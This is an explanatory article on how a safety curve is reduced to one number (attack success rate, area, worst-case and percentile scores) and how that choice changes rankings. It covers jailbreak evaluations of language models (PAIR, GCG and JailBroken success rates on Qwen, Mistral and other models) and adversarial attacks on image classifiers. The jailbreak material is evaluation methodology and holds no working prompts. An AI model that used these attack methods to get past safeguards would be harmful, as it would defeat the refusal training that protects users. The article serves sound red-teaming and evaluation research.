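# How summarising a safety curve as one number changes which model looks safer

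## Safety curves and the single numbers drawn from them

A safety curve is a graph of how often an AI model fails a safety test as some quantity in the test varies, most often a quantity that an attacker spends. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, for instance, and testers then look for prompts that get past the refusal, which people in the field call jailbreaks. A tester who allows one attempt per request may find that almost nothing gets through. With a thousand attempts per request, far more does. The share of requests that get through, plotted against the number of attempts, is a safety curve. Because it plots failure, lower is safer. (Papers on image classifiers often plot the accuracy that survives the attack, which is the same curve upside down.)

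Published comparisons rarely use the whole curve. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation for language models, describes the attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks, as the most widely used measure. It also warns that researchers have not agreed on what counts as a success. The judge, which is the program or model that grades each answer, makes that decision. Research on image classifiers shows the same pattern. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) looked at 22 papers from three leading conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one strength of attack.

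One number per model fits in a table and lets people settle an argument quickly. But when two models' curves cross, two reasonable summaries of the same tests can rank the models in opposite orders, even if the testing contains no mistakes.

### What the curve plots, and against what

The formal definition comes from work on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) defined a curve that shows, for each size of perturbation (a small change to the input, such as the pixels of an image), the share of inputs the classifier could get wrong after a change of that size or smaller. They proposed this curve as a replacement for "point-wise" measures, which fix one size in advance.

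The same definition works for anything an attacker can spend. Call the amount the budget, $b$, and call each request, image or scenario in the test a case. Every case $i$ has a break budget $t_i$, the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on it. The safety curve of model $M$ over $n$ cases is then

$$F_M(b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[t_i\le b],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the case has broken by budget $b$ and 0 if it has not. So the curve is the cumulative distribution of break budgets. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, point out that this makes the whole curve cheap to draw for some attacks: if an attack searches for the smallest change that works, the tester only has to sort the cases by the size it found.

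This kind of curve never falls as the attacker's resources increase, because an attacker with more resources can always use fewer. Carlini and colleagues treat a falling curve as a sign that the attack has a bug. The measured curve is a lower bound on the true one, because the tester may not have found the way to break each case that needs the fewest resources, and a better attack can only raise the curve.

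Several quantities can go on the horizontal axis. For images it is usually the size of the perturbation, but *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a second curve that shows the number of attack iterations. It gives the example of two defences whose accuracy drops to zero, one after 10 iterations and the other after 100. The second is harder to break. For language models the axis may show attempts, turns of conversation, steps of retraining or the amount of computation the attacker uses. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots failure against floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps needed to run the attack.

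Filters that screen requests differ slightly because the defender moves along the axis by setting the score above which the filter blocks. Their usual summary, the area under the ROC curve, averages over those thresholds rather than over attackers' budgets.

A threat model sets out what security researchers assume about an attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker's budget is one of the capabilities, and anyone who summarises a safety curve as one number is assuming something about that budget, whether or not they say so.

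### Fixed-budget and area scores

The simplest summary is the height of the curve at one budget, $F_M(b_0)$. ASR@N, the share of cases in which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds, is a fixed-budget score with $b_0=N$. A fixed-budget score doesn't show how early the attacks succeeded. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare a model that writes a defamatory article at the first request with one that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. Both models score 100% at ten attempts.

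An area score averages the height of the curve over a range of budgets, with weights $w(b)$ that add up to one:

$$\text{Area}_w(M)=\int F_M(b)\,w(b)\,db.$$

An area score is the expected failure rate when $w$ is the distribution of attackers' budgets. An attacker with budget $b$ who picks a case at random succeeds with probability $F_M(b)$, and averaging this over the attackers gives the integral above. Structural engineers use the same calculation to find the probability that a bridge collapses, with the load in place of the attacker's budget and the bridge's strength in place of the break budget. A fixed-budget score is the special case in which every attacker has the same budget, $b_0$.

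The reading assumes that rich and poor attackers go after the same mix of cases, which may well be false. For one of the models that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, the computing needed to reach a 50% failure rate differed about fivefold between harassment and cybercrime, the categories of harm at the two extremes. If well-funded attackers mostly want help with cybercrime, a curve drawn over all categories gives the wrong success rate for them, and no choice of $w$ can correct the error.

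Some scores that look quite different turn out to be area scores. Carlini and colleagues suggest the mean distance to the nearest successful perturbation as a good single number when the attack has no size limit. That mean equals the area above the failure curve, with every unit of distance counting equally. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, object that the usual rate gives the same credit to a jailbreak that works at once and one that takes hundreds of queries. They score each success as $1-0.2(K/N)^2$, where $K$ is the number of extra queries it took and $N$ the most it could have taken. Integration by parts turns the average of these scores into

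$$0.8\,F_M(N)+\int_0^N F_M(k)\,\frac{0.4\,k}{N^2}\,dk.$$

With the penalty set at 0.2, 80% of the weight is still on the full budget and the other 20% also leans towards large budgets, so this is a mild correction to the fixed-budget score. The correction is even weaker for PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. All three PAIR scores that Menon and Cheng report are exactly four-fifths of the ordinary rate (60% becomes 48% on the model Zephyr-7B, for example). The formula gives this result when every success receives the full penalty, and a uniform penalty cannot show whether a model broke early or late.

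### Worst-case scores

A worst-case score uses the curve's maximum instead of its average. Over budgets, it is $\max_b F_M(b)$, which is also the highest area score that any choice of weights could produce. If the curve never falls, the worst-case score equals the fixed-budget score at the largest budget the tester chose.

The maximum over attacks is less trivial, and it comes in two versions. Write $t_{i,a}$ for the budget at which attack $a$ breaks case $i$, and $F_{M,a}$ for the curve under that attack. Then

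$$\max_a F_{M,a}(b)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a \mathbf{1}[t_{i,a}\le b]$$

are the failure rate under the single best attack and the share of cases that at least one attack breaks. Carlini and colleagues recommend the case-by-case version. They report that in practice the two are often close for image classifiers.

For jailbreaks, the gap can be wide. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR against Mistral-7B on 100 harmful requests, using each of PAIR's three instruction templates. After three rounds of rewriting, the templates had succeeded on 53, 55 and 69 requests. The mean success rate is 59%, the best template's rate is 69%, and 88% of the requests succeeded with at least one template.

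The 88% figure, however, allows the attacker more queries. Running all three templates for three rounds takes up to nine queries per request, compared with three for an attacker who uses only one template. When both attackers are limited to three queries, the one who uses a single template does better. One round with each template broke 48% of the requests, fewer than three rounds with even the weakest template. A case-by-case worst case assumes an attacker who can run every attack on the list, so the tester should plot it at the total number of queries those attacks require.

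Averaging failure rates over attacks can also make a different model look safer than taking the maximum does. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional safety training. They used three attacks: PAIR; GCG, which uses the model's internal weights to search for a string of characters that gets it to answer; and JailBroken, which picks from eight ready-made prompt templates. The table gives each model's failure rates at ten attempts on 200 harmful requests, followed by the mean and maximum across the three attacks.

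| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| JailBroken | 86% | 83% |
| Mean of the three | 73% | 75% |
| Highest of the three | 98% | 83% |

The original model looks slightly safer on the mean, but the safety-trained version looks safer by 15 points on the maximum. The mean suits attackers who pick a method blindly, and the maximum suits those who know which method works best on the model they are attacking. Attackers who cannot download the weights cannot run GCG directly, and when GCG is excluded, the safety-trained version looks safer on both scores.

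### Percentile scores

The summaries so far fix a budget, or a spread of budgets, and report a failure rate. A percentile score fixes the failure rate and reports the budget:

$$b_\tau(M)=\min\{b: F_M(b)\ge\tau\}.$$

Here higher is safer. Ehghaghi and colleagues use $\tau=50\%$ and measure the budget in computing. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) calls the same idea Budget@$\tau$, counts attempts, and predicts the figure from small tests, so that nobody has to run the thousands of attempts it may stand for. The median distance to a successful perturbation, which Carlini and colleagues list beside the mean, is the percentile score at 50%. (People also use "percentile" for something else, a chosen rank among results across scenarios, such as the worst 5% of them. That kind needs no budget axis.)

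A percentile score suits a defender who can say how much failure is tolerable and wants to know what budget an attacker needs to exceed it. The score can't distinguish between curves that never reach $\tau$. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested a model from an early training stage of the Tulu 3 family, and at ten attempts that model failed 31% of the time under GCG and 42% under PAIR. The 50% budget is infinite for both attacks, so both score as equally ineffective.

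### One pair of curves, nine scores

This example uses two invented models, tested at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts per request. Model A is hard to break in a few attempts but gives way after many. Model B breaks fairly often on the first attempt but holds up well against further attempts.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at 1 attempt | 1% | 20% | A |
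| Failure rate at 10 attempts | 5% | 25% | A |
| Failure rate at 100 attempts | 30% | 35% | A |
| Failure rate at 1,000 attempts | 80% | 50% | B |
| Area, logarithmic axis | 25.2% | 31.7% | A |
| Area, linear axis | 51.2% | 41.2% | B |
| Highest failure rate over the budgets | 80% | 50% | B |
| Attempts until 25% of cases fail | about 63 | 10 | A |
| Attempts until 50% of cases fail | about 250 | 1,000 | B |

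The area rows use the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and averages the height underneath. Between 1 and 10 attempts model A's average height is 3%, between 10 and 100 it is 17.5%, and between 100 and 1,000 it is 55%. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold step has the same width, the three count equally:

$$\frac{3+17.5+55}{3}=25.2.$$

On a linear axis the steps are 9, 90 and 900 attempts wide, and the last one swamps the others:

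$$\frac{9\times 3+90\times 17.5+900\times 55}{999}=51.2.$$

The two percentile figures for model A are based on straight lines drawn on the logarithmic axis. Straight lines on a linear axis would give about 82 and 460 attempts instead, but the same model would be ahead at both percentiles.

### Dominance and crossing

The choice of summary cannot reverse the ranking of two models if one curve lies at or below the other at every budget. If $F_A(b)\le F_B(b)$ for all $b$, model A dominates model B. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance between the two sets of break budgets. The proof takes one line for each summary.

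- At any fixed budget, A's score is no higher than B's by assumption.
- The difference between the area scores is $\int (F_B-F_A)\,w\,db$, and neither factor is ever negative.
- At every budget $F_A(b)\le F_B(b)\le\max F_B$, so A's maximum cannot exceed B's.
- Any budget at which A has reached a failure rate of $\tau$ is one at which B has reached it too, so A cannot get there first.

The models may tie on some of these scores, but the dominated one never comes out ahead.

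If model A does at least as well as model B under each attack separately, it also does at least as well under the strongest single attack. This doesn't necessarily hold when the worst case is taken request by request, so that a request counts as broken if any attack breaks it. Suppose two attacks each break the same 50 of 100 requests on B, while on A they break 40 each with no overlap. A is safer against either attack alone, but an attacker who tries both breaks 80 requests on A and 50 on B. Dominance therefore has to be checked separately on the curves for the combined attack.

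Dominance can also save testers some work. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tests image classifiers with low-compute and high-compute bundles of attacks. If a new classifier under the low-compute bundle fails more often, at every perturbation size, than an established one did under the high-compute bundle, the tester can stop, because further attacks could only make the new one look worse.

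Once the curves cross, some weights favour each model. Suppose B fails more often than A by $d_1$ at budget $b_1$, and A fails more often than B by $d_2$ at budget $b_2$. If a share $p$ of attackers have budget $b_2$ and the rest have $b_1$, A has the lower expected failure rate exactly when

$$p<\frac{d_1}{d_1+d_2}.$$

In the table, B is 20 points worse at 10 attempts and A is 30 points worse at 1,000. If every attacker makes either 10 or 1,000 attempts, A is therefore safer as long as fewer than 40% make 1,000. A smooth spread of budgets works the same way if enough of it is close to one of the two points. Percentile scores also switch from favouring A to favouring B at the height where the curves cross. Here that is about 37%, so a tester who asks how many attempts it takes for 30% of cases to fail will prefer A, and one who asks about 40% will prefer B.

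Reporting failure rates at a few more perturbation sizes does not rule out a crossing between them. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no member in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier fails less at every size on one list and the other fails less at every size on the other. Their construction puts data points along a line, with one classifier's boundary at each end, and spaces the points so that the two failure curves rise in alternate steps and cross repeatedly. With $n$ sizes on each list, the curves in this construction are never more than $1/(4n+1)$ apart, about 2.4 percentage points for ten sizes, so the theorem shows that repeated reversals are possible but not that they are large. The gaps around a single crossing can be much larger. In a toy example from the same paper, doubling the perturbation size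 takes one classifier from no failures to failing on all the data, while the other fails on half the data at both sizes. Risse and colleagues also found crossings among published image classifiers.

### The scale of the axis is a claim about attackers

The linear and logarithmic areas in the table come from identical data but differ because changing the axis changes the weight on each budget. If a tester plots the curve against $g(b)$ instead of $b$, the area score weights each budget in proportion to the slope $g'(b)$. A linear axis has a constant slope, so the score weights every budget from 1 to 1,000 attempts as if it were equally common among attackers. About 90% of attackers would then make more than 100 attempts, fewer than 1% would make under 10, and the median attacker would make about 500. On a logarithmic axis, the weight is proportional to $1/b$, so a third of attackers would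 fall in each tenfold range and the median would be about 32 attempts. A tester who picks a logarithmic axis to make the plot easier to read and then computes the area is also assuming this distribution of attackers.

Where the axis ends matters for the same reason. If the testers of models A and B had stopped at 100 attempts, the linear area would have favoured A, by 16.2% to 29.3%. Scionis and colleagues integrate up to the same limit for every classifier they rank, which at least keeps the comparison fair. They also caution that an area doesn't show whether a classifier is strong against small perturbations or large ones, and advise choosing between two classifiers by comparing the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

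Of the summaries above, only the area score depends on the scale. Stretching the axis does not change which curve is higher at a given budget, which has the higher maximum, or which reaches 50% first. Replacing the quantity on the axis can change more, because the conversion between two quantities can differ from model to model. Ehghaghi and colleagues used the JailBroken templates to attack the 0.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. At ten attempts the small model failed 99% of the time and the large one 94%, so they look about equally weak when measured by attempts. But the large model took nearly three times as much computing to reach 50%, 22.8 trillion operations against 8.2 trillion. Part of that difference arises because a bigger model takes more computing to run.

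Whether the cost of an attack's computation should count as protection depends on who pays it. An attacker who runs the model on rented hardware pays for every operation, but when an attacker uses a free chatbot, the company pays. The chatbot attacker is limited instead by the number of attempts they can make before someone notices. Menon and Cheng count calls to the model rather than computation because each call gives the operator another chance to detect the attack. They did not test how well such detection works.

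## Image classifiers attacked with growing perturbations

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers have known for more than a decade that small changes to the pixels, which people often can't notice, can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. They call a change chosen to do this an adversarial perturbation. Its size is the attacker's budget, and they call the resulting safety curve a robustness curve.

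### How to measure the size of a change

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of photographs in ten categories. Each photograph is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, making 3,072 numbers in total. The most common measure of a perturbation, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, is the largest change to any one of those numbers. Researchers write its limit as ε. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. When these values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of the original steps. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On the same 0 to 1 scale, an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 steps each.

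The height of the curve at a given ε is the robust error. An image that the classifier gets wrong before any perturbation counts as a failure at every ε, so the curve starts at the ordinary error rate. Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which starts at zero because it counts only images where a perturbation changes the classifier's answer.

Testers can't check every possible change, so they run an attack program and record what it finds. The usual one, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the classifier's internal weights to calculate whether raising or lowering each colour value would make the right answer less likely. It takes a small step in that direction, trims any change larger than ε, and repeats. In adversarial training, the most common defence, developers run PGD while they train the classifier and teach it the right answers for the altered images.

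The choice of norm alone can reverse a ranking. For a linear classifier, which separates two categories with a flat boundary, Göpfert and colleagues show that switching norms only stretches the curve sideways. The amount of stretch depends on the classifier's weights, so it can differ between two classifiers. Risse and colleagues construct a pair of linear classifiers whose curves cross in the $\ell_2$ norm but not in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

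They also found a practical case in two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with maximum margin regularisation (MMR), which pushes the boundaries between categories away from the training images. One was trained to resist $\ell_2$ changes of size 0.1, and the other to resist changes in every norm at once. The first was safer than the second against $\ell_\infty$ changes of size 2/255, but less safe against the $\ell_2$ changes it was trained to resist. Both sizes are common choices in the literature.

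### Crossings between published classifiers

Risse and colleagues compared five publicly released CIFAR-10 classifiers that share a small network design but were trained differently. The table gives their failure rates under PGD attacks at three perturbation sizes, measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. KW training, named after Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, minimises an upper bound on the loss that any permitted perturbation could cause.

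| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| KW | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| MMR for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Of the four defences, adversarial training has the lowest failure rate at a perturbation size of 1/255 and the highest at 8/255, where it is 19 points above KW. Linear interpolation between the measured points suggests that those two curves cross near 2/255. All of these sizes are within the usual range for published tests on CIFAR-10, which typically use values up to 10/255.

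KW looks safer on most summaries. Its average failure rate between 1/255 and 8/255 is 59%, against 68% for adversarial training. Averaged on a logarithmic axis, the rates are 55% and 62%. Half the images fail at about 2.5/255 for KW and 2.2/255 for adversarial training. Adversarial training looks safer only on summaries based on very small perturbations, such as the failure rate at 1/255 or the size at which 40% of images fail. If every attacker uses either 1/255 or 8/255, adversarial training is safer when fewer than 21% of them use the larger size.

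The test set has 10,000 images, so the gaps are too large to be sampling error. But Risse and colleagues tested only one trained network per method, and a second training run might shift the results by a few points. A shift of that size could matter for the 5-point gap at 1/255 but would hardly affect the 19-point gap at 8/255.

Larger networks also produce crossings, though some matter less. Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, a variant that lets developers trade accuracy on clean images against accuracy on attacked ones. TRADES failed less often than adversarial training at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255 in colour steps) and more often at ε = 0.15 (about 38/255). Both sizes are above the usual range. At 8/255, under BIM, an attack that closely resembles PGD, TRADES failed on 43% of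 images and adversarial training on 52%. A buyer who worries only about changes too small to notice can ignore this crossing.

In the same tests, two popular scores disagree about which of two classifiers is safer at ordinary perturbation sizes. Dong and colleagues reported both the median perturbation needed to cause a failure and the accuracy at 8/255. One of their classifiers, Convex, comes from the same line of work as KW. Another, RSE, adds random noise inside the network and averages the resulting predictions. With no attacker, Convex fails on 34% of images and RSE on 14%, but RSE loses this lead as the perturbations grow. Under BIM, the median perturbation is 0.016 for Convex and 0.018 for RSE, so RSE looks slightly safer. At 8/255, which is about 0.031, Convex fails on 66% and RSE on 77%, so Convex looks safer.

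The result depends partly on the attack. Under another attack, DeepFool, RSE does better than Convex on both scores. A tester who judges each classifier by its worst result across the four white-box attacks (those that use the classifier's internal weights) would still prefer Convex at 8/255, with 67% against 77% for RSE.

### A bend at the training size

A developer who knows which perturbation size ε the testers will use can train the classifier specifically for that size. The slope of a safety curve shows how many images the classifier starts to misclassify at each size, so a sudden change in slope means that many images start to be misclassified at nearly the same size. Risse and colleagues found such a change in the curves of two classifiers, one trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). In both cases it came at about ε = 0.1, the size the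 developers had used in training.

Risse and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have overfitted to that size. Training may have moved the boundaries between categories only slightly more than 0.1 away from many images. In the previous section's toy example, one classifier goes from no failures to failing on everything as ε doubles for the same reason. Its wavy boundary stays slightly more than ε away from every data point. Testing such a classifier only at the training ε makes it look safer than testing it at slightly larger sizes would. The bend is only suggestive evidence, because Risse and colleagues did not retrain the classifiers at other sizes to see whether it moved. They report no bend for the CIFAR-10 classifier trained in the same way.

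Failures just above the perturbation size used in training are a defect only if the right answer is still clear at that size. To check this, Risse and colleagues measured the distance between images of different categories. The two most similar MNIST digits from different categories differ by 0.88 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so a change of 0.2 is far too small to turn one into the other, and a good classifier should still give the right answer.

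On other datasets, errors become unavoidable at smaller perturbations. If two images from different categories are close enough, an attacker can change both into the same image halfway between them, and any label the classifier gives that image will be wrong for one of them. The closest such pair in CIFAR-10 is 0.27 apart, so a classifier could in principle get every image right for changes up to half that distance, about 34/255. In a dataset of German traffic signs, the closest pair is only 0.07 apart, and the limit is about 9/255. An area score computed up to the same ε on both datasets would penalise the traffic-sign classifier for errors that no classifier could avoid.

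### The case for one fixed size

Crossing curves are a smaller problem than bad measurements, and a fixed ε makes good measurements easier. In 2021, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that fixes ε at 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They were trying to sort out a literature of more than 3,000 papers in which many developers had tested their own defences with weak attacks.

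In one case, such a test understated the failure rate by 45 percentage points, more than twice the largest gap between adversarial training and KW. The defence failed on 48% of images according to its developers, on 82% under the leaderboard's standard attack, and on 93% when one part of that attack was run from 30 random starting points.

The standard attack, AutoAttack, runs four programs in turn, and each one tries only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. It gives a worst-case score, taken image by image, at one perturbation budget, ε. Fixing ε saves computation because the tester can drop an image as soon as any program breaks it. Drawing the whole curve takes more computation because testers have to rerun many attacks at different perturbation sizes. Croce and colleagues exclude defences that standard attacks can't test reliably, such as classifiers that give random answers.

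Fixing ε also lets the leaderboard compare training methods that had the same goal, because Croce and colleagues chose budgets that match the ones developers used in training. The leaderboard is less useful for choosing a classifier for a particular job. A network trained for 2/255 is at a disadvantage at 8/255, and a network whose curve bends upwards just above 8/255 is not penalised. The choice of 8/255 is also mostly a convention. It is far enough below 34/255 that the right answer stays clear, but so are 4/255 and 16/255. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

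### Whether ordinary mistakes count

The leaderboard lists accuracy on unaltered images beside robust accuracy. In 2021, every model with high robust accuracy at 8/255 still made noticeably more mistakes on unaltered images than a network with standard training. So the accuracy curves of defended and undefended classifiers usually cross at a perturbation size near zero.

In Dong and colleagues' tests with no attacker, the undefended network failed on 7% of CIFAR-10 images and TRADES on 15%. Under BIM at 8/255, the undefended network failed on every image and TRADES on 43%. The undefended network therefore makes fewer mistakes overall if attackers alter fewer than about 12% of the images in this way. That calculation counts all mistakes equally, but someone who runs a filter for banned images may care much more about the ones attackers cause.

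One response is to take ordinary mistakes out of the robustness score. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, propose the half-distortion, the size of change that cuts a classifier's accuracy to half of its starting value. They measure size as the root mean square change per colour value, in steps from 0 to 255. They found that accuracy $\eta$ falls roughly exponentially as the distortion $D$ grows:

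$$\eta(D)=\eta(0)\,e^{-\lambda D},\qquad D_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}.$$

The formula fitted the measurements closely, with an average $R^2$ of 99%. The score is a percentile, but it counts only the images that the classifier initially got right.

That detail greatly changes some rankings. The next table compares AlexNet, an early deep network that classifies 57% of the ImageNet test images correctly, with the much newer RegNetY, which classifies 86% correctly. The third and fourth rows follow from the exponential formula. The last row describes a black-box attacker, who sees only the classifier's answers and can make up to 5,000 queries per image.

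| Summary | AlexNet | RegNetY | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with no attack | 43% | 14% | RegNetY |
| Half-distortion, attacker has the weights | 0.19 | 0.11 | AlexNet |
| Distortion at which half of all images fail | 0.035 | 0.086 | RegNetY |
| Mean distortion needed for a failure | 0.156 | 0.136 | AlexNet |
| Half-distortion, black-box attacker | 2.17 | 4.94 | RegNetY |

AlexNet starts with far fewer correct answers than RegNetY but loses them more slowly as the distortion grows. According to the formula, the two curves cross at a distortion of about 0.16, where both networks fail on 68% of images. At any smaller distortion, RegNetY classifies more images correctly, including at 0.11, its own half-distortion. The half-distortion is a reasonable measure for studying how training affects the boundaries between categories, but a score that includes mistakes on unaltered images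 would be better for choosing between these two networks.

The mean in the fourth row favours AlexNet only because of the images it still classifies correctly after large changes, and that result depends on the exponential formula holding at large distortions. Both networks are extremely fragile when the attacker has the weights. A distortion of 0.19 means changing about one colour value in 28 by a single step.

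An exponential curve has one rate of decay, so two such curves cannot cross once ordinary mistakes are excluded. Some of the crossings described above require curves of other shapes. In Risse and colleagues' data, each extra 1/255 of perturbation removes about 20% of the adversarially trained classifier's remaining accuracy between 1/255 and 4/255, and about 29% between 4/255 and 8/255. This does not contradict Maho and colleagues' fit, which used different data and a different norm. For a classifier like this, the half-distortion is one point on the curve and gives little information about the rest.

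### The strength of the attack

A safety curve can also mislead when the attack behind it is weak. Dong and colleagues attacked RSE with NES, a black-box program that estimates how to change an image by testing many slightly different versions on the classifier. At 8/255, RSE failed on only 20% of images and TRADES on 33%. RSE looked like the safest of all eight classifiers because its random noise had spoiled the estimates. Under NATTACK, another black-box program that needs no extra access, RSE failed on 51% of images and TRADES on 44%. Under BIM, which uses the classifier's weights, the figures were 77% and 43%. RSE's lead under NES came from the tester's choice of program, since a black-box attacker could also have used NATTACK.

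Cinà, Rony and colleagues, in *AttackBench* (2025), rank the attacks themselves, over the whole curve. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and limited each to 2,000 passes through the network per image. For every image they kept the smallest successful change that any program had found, and combined these into the curve of an ideal attacker. An attack's score on one network is

$$\frac{\eta(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{\eta(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{ideal}}},$$

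where $\eta(0)$ is the network's accuracy on unaltered images, $\varepsilon_0$ the size at which the ideal attacker breaks every image, and $A$ the area under the accuracy curve up to that size. The top of the fraction is the area that the attack adds to the failure curve above its starting height. An attack that matches the ideal curve scores 1 and one that breaks nothing scores 0. The final ranking averages the scores over several networks.

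They scale the areas this way because they consider raw areas incomparable between networks with different accuracy on unaltered images. That is a sound reason when ranking attacks. When ranking classifiers, however, a buyer may want the raw area up to a common limit, because it still gives the expected failure rate across attackers of varying strength, including errors the classifier would make without an attack.

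Cinà and colleagues tested two versions of an attack called APGD on CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the values. The original code scored 91%, while a version in a popular software library scored 26%. They traced the difference to a setting that made the library version restart five times and run out of its allowance. Two laboratories could therefore both report testing the same classifier "with APGD" and get very different curves.

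Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, recombined parts of well-known attacks into 576 attacks, none of which gave the lowest accuracy at every budget. They therefore drew a lower envelope, the lowest accuracy any of the attacks reached at each budget, and scored each attack by the area between its accuracy curve and the envelope. The envelope uses one attack for all images at a given budget, whereas the ideal curve of Cinà and colleagues can use a different attack for each image.

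Sheatsley and colleagues also show that a percentile score can mislead when its threshold is extreme. Researchers often rank attacks by the budget they need to push accuracy below 1%. On MNIST, DeepFool and a related attack, FAB, made accuracy drop almost vertically at tiny budgets, but neither quite got it down to 1%. The usual rule therefore treated both as needing an infinite budget and ranked them 136th and 137th of 192 attacks, although they were clearly among the strongest on the plot.

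### Nine kinds of attack at once

Besides adjusting colour values within a norm bound, real attackers can shift pixels sideways, warp the picture or exploit image compression. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. Their summary had to cover types as well as strengths, and to allow for some attacks being much harder to resist than others.

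Their answer is the competitiveness ratio. For each attack $P$ they trained a standard network, ResNet-18, specifically to resist that attack, and used its accuracy $\text{acc}^*(P)$ as the mark to aim for. A classifier $h$ then gets an average score and a worst-case score over the set $K$ of attacks, which also includes the case of no attack:

$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{100}{|K|}\sum_{P\in K}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\,\min_{P\in K}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}.$$

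Higher is safer for both. A score of 100 means the classifier does as well as the specialists, and larger networks can score higher.

In the 2023 results, no classifier ranked in the top three on both the average and the worst-case score. The best averages were 67.8, 65.4 and 63.5. The first and third belonged to classifiers trained on three norms at once, and the second to one trained on $\ell_2$ changes with a million extra synthetic images. The best worst-case scores were 3.3, 3.0 and 2.5, from the classifiers ranked fourth to sixth on the average. Two of these were trained against changes measured by visual similarity, and the other was not trained on attacks.

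The reversal matters much less than it seems, because every classifier scores close to zero under its worst attack. The classifier with the best average score beats each of the three worst-case leaders by at least 4 points on the average and trails them by at most 3.3 points on the worst case. A program that answered "ship" for every picture would be right on a tenth of CIFAR-10 whatever the attacker did, so it would score at least 10 and top the worst-case table. Worst-case scores this low are a poor guide to which classifier to use, although they show that none of them is safe against an attacker who can pick from all 180 attacks.

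The choice between the two scores can also affect when a developer stops training, and therefore which network they end up with. When Dai and colleagues trained a network against changes measured by visual similarity, its average score generally rose with more training, but its worst-case score fell. The fall was caused by elastic attacks, which warp the picture. The worst-case score rose for every other type of attack.

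Even the order within the worst-case top three depends on how the score is calculated. Dai and colleagues also tried dividing each classifier's lowest accuracy over all attacks by the specialists' lowest accuracy, instead of dividing attack by attack and taking the lowest ratio. The same three classifiers stayed on top, but in reverse order. Suppose, for example, that the specialists get 80% against one attack and 20% against a harder one, while classifier X gets 8% and 4% and classifier Y gets 12% and 3%. X's ratios are 10% and 20%, and Y's are both 15%, so Y has the better minimum ratio. But X wins under the other version because its lowest accuracy is 4%, against Y's 3%. Dividing attack by attack penalises a classifier for doing badly where the specialists do well. The other version uses only the classifier's lowest accuracy, which is what matters to an attacker who just wants the highest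 chance of success.

Dai and colleagues' third measure, the stability constant, looks for sudden drops between attacks of similar difficulty:

$$L(h)=\max_{P_1,P_2}\frac{|\text{acc}(h,P_1)-\text{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}.$$

Here $s(P)$ is the specialist's error rate, which measures difficulty, $P_1$ is an attack within the range used in training (or no attack), and $P_2$ is any attack whose difficulty is within 3 percentage points of that of $P_1$. A lower constant is better. Since $P_1$ depends on the training, Dai and colleagues advise comparing only classifiers trained on the same attacks. The developers of the third classifier in the worst-case table used no attacks in training, so comparing its constant of 1.75 with those of the other two (about 5,000 and 5,800) means little.

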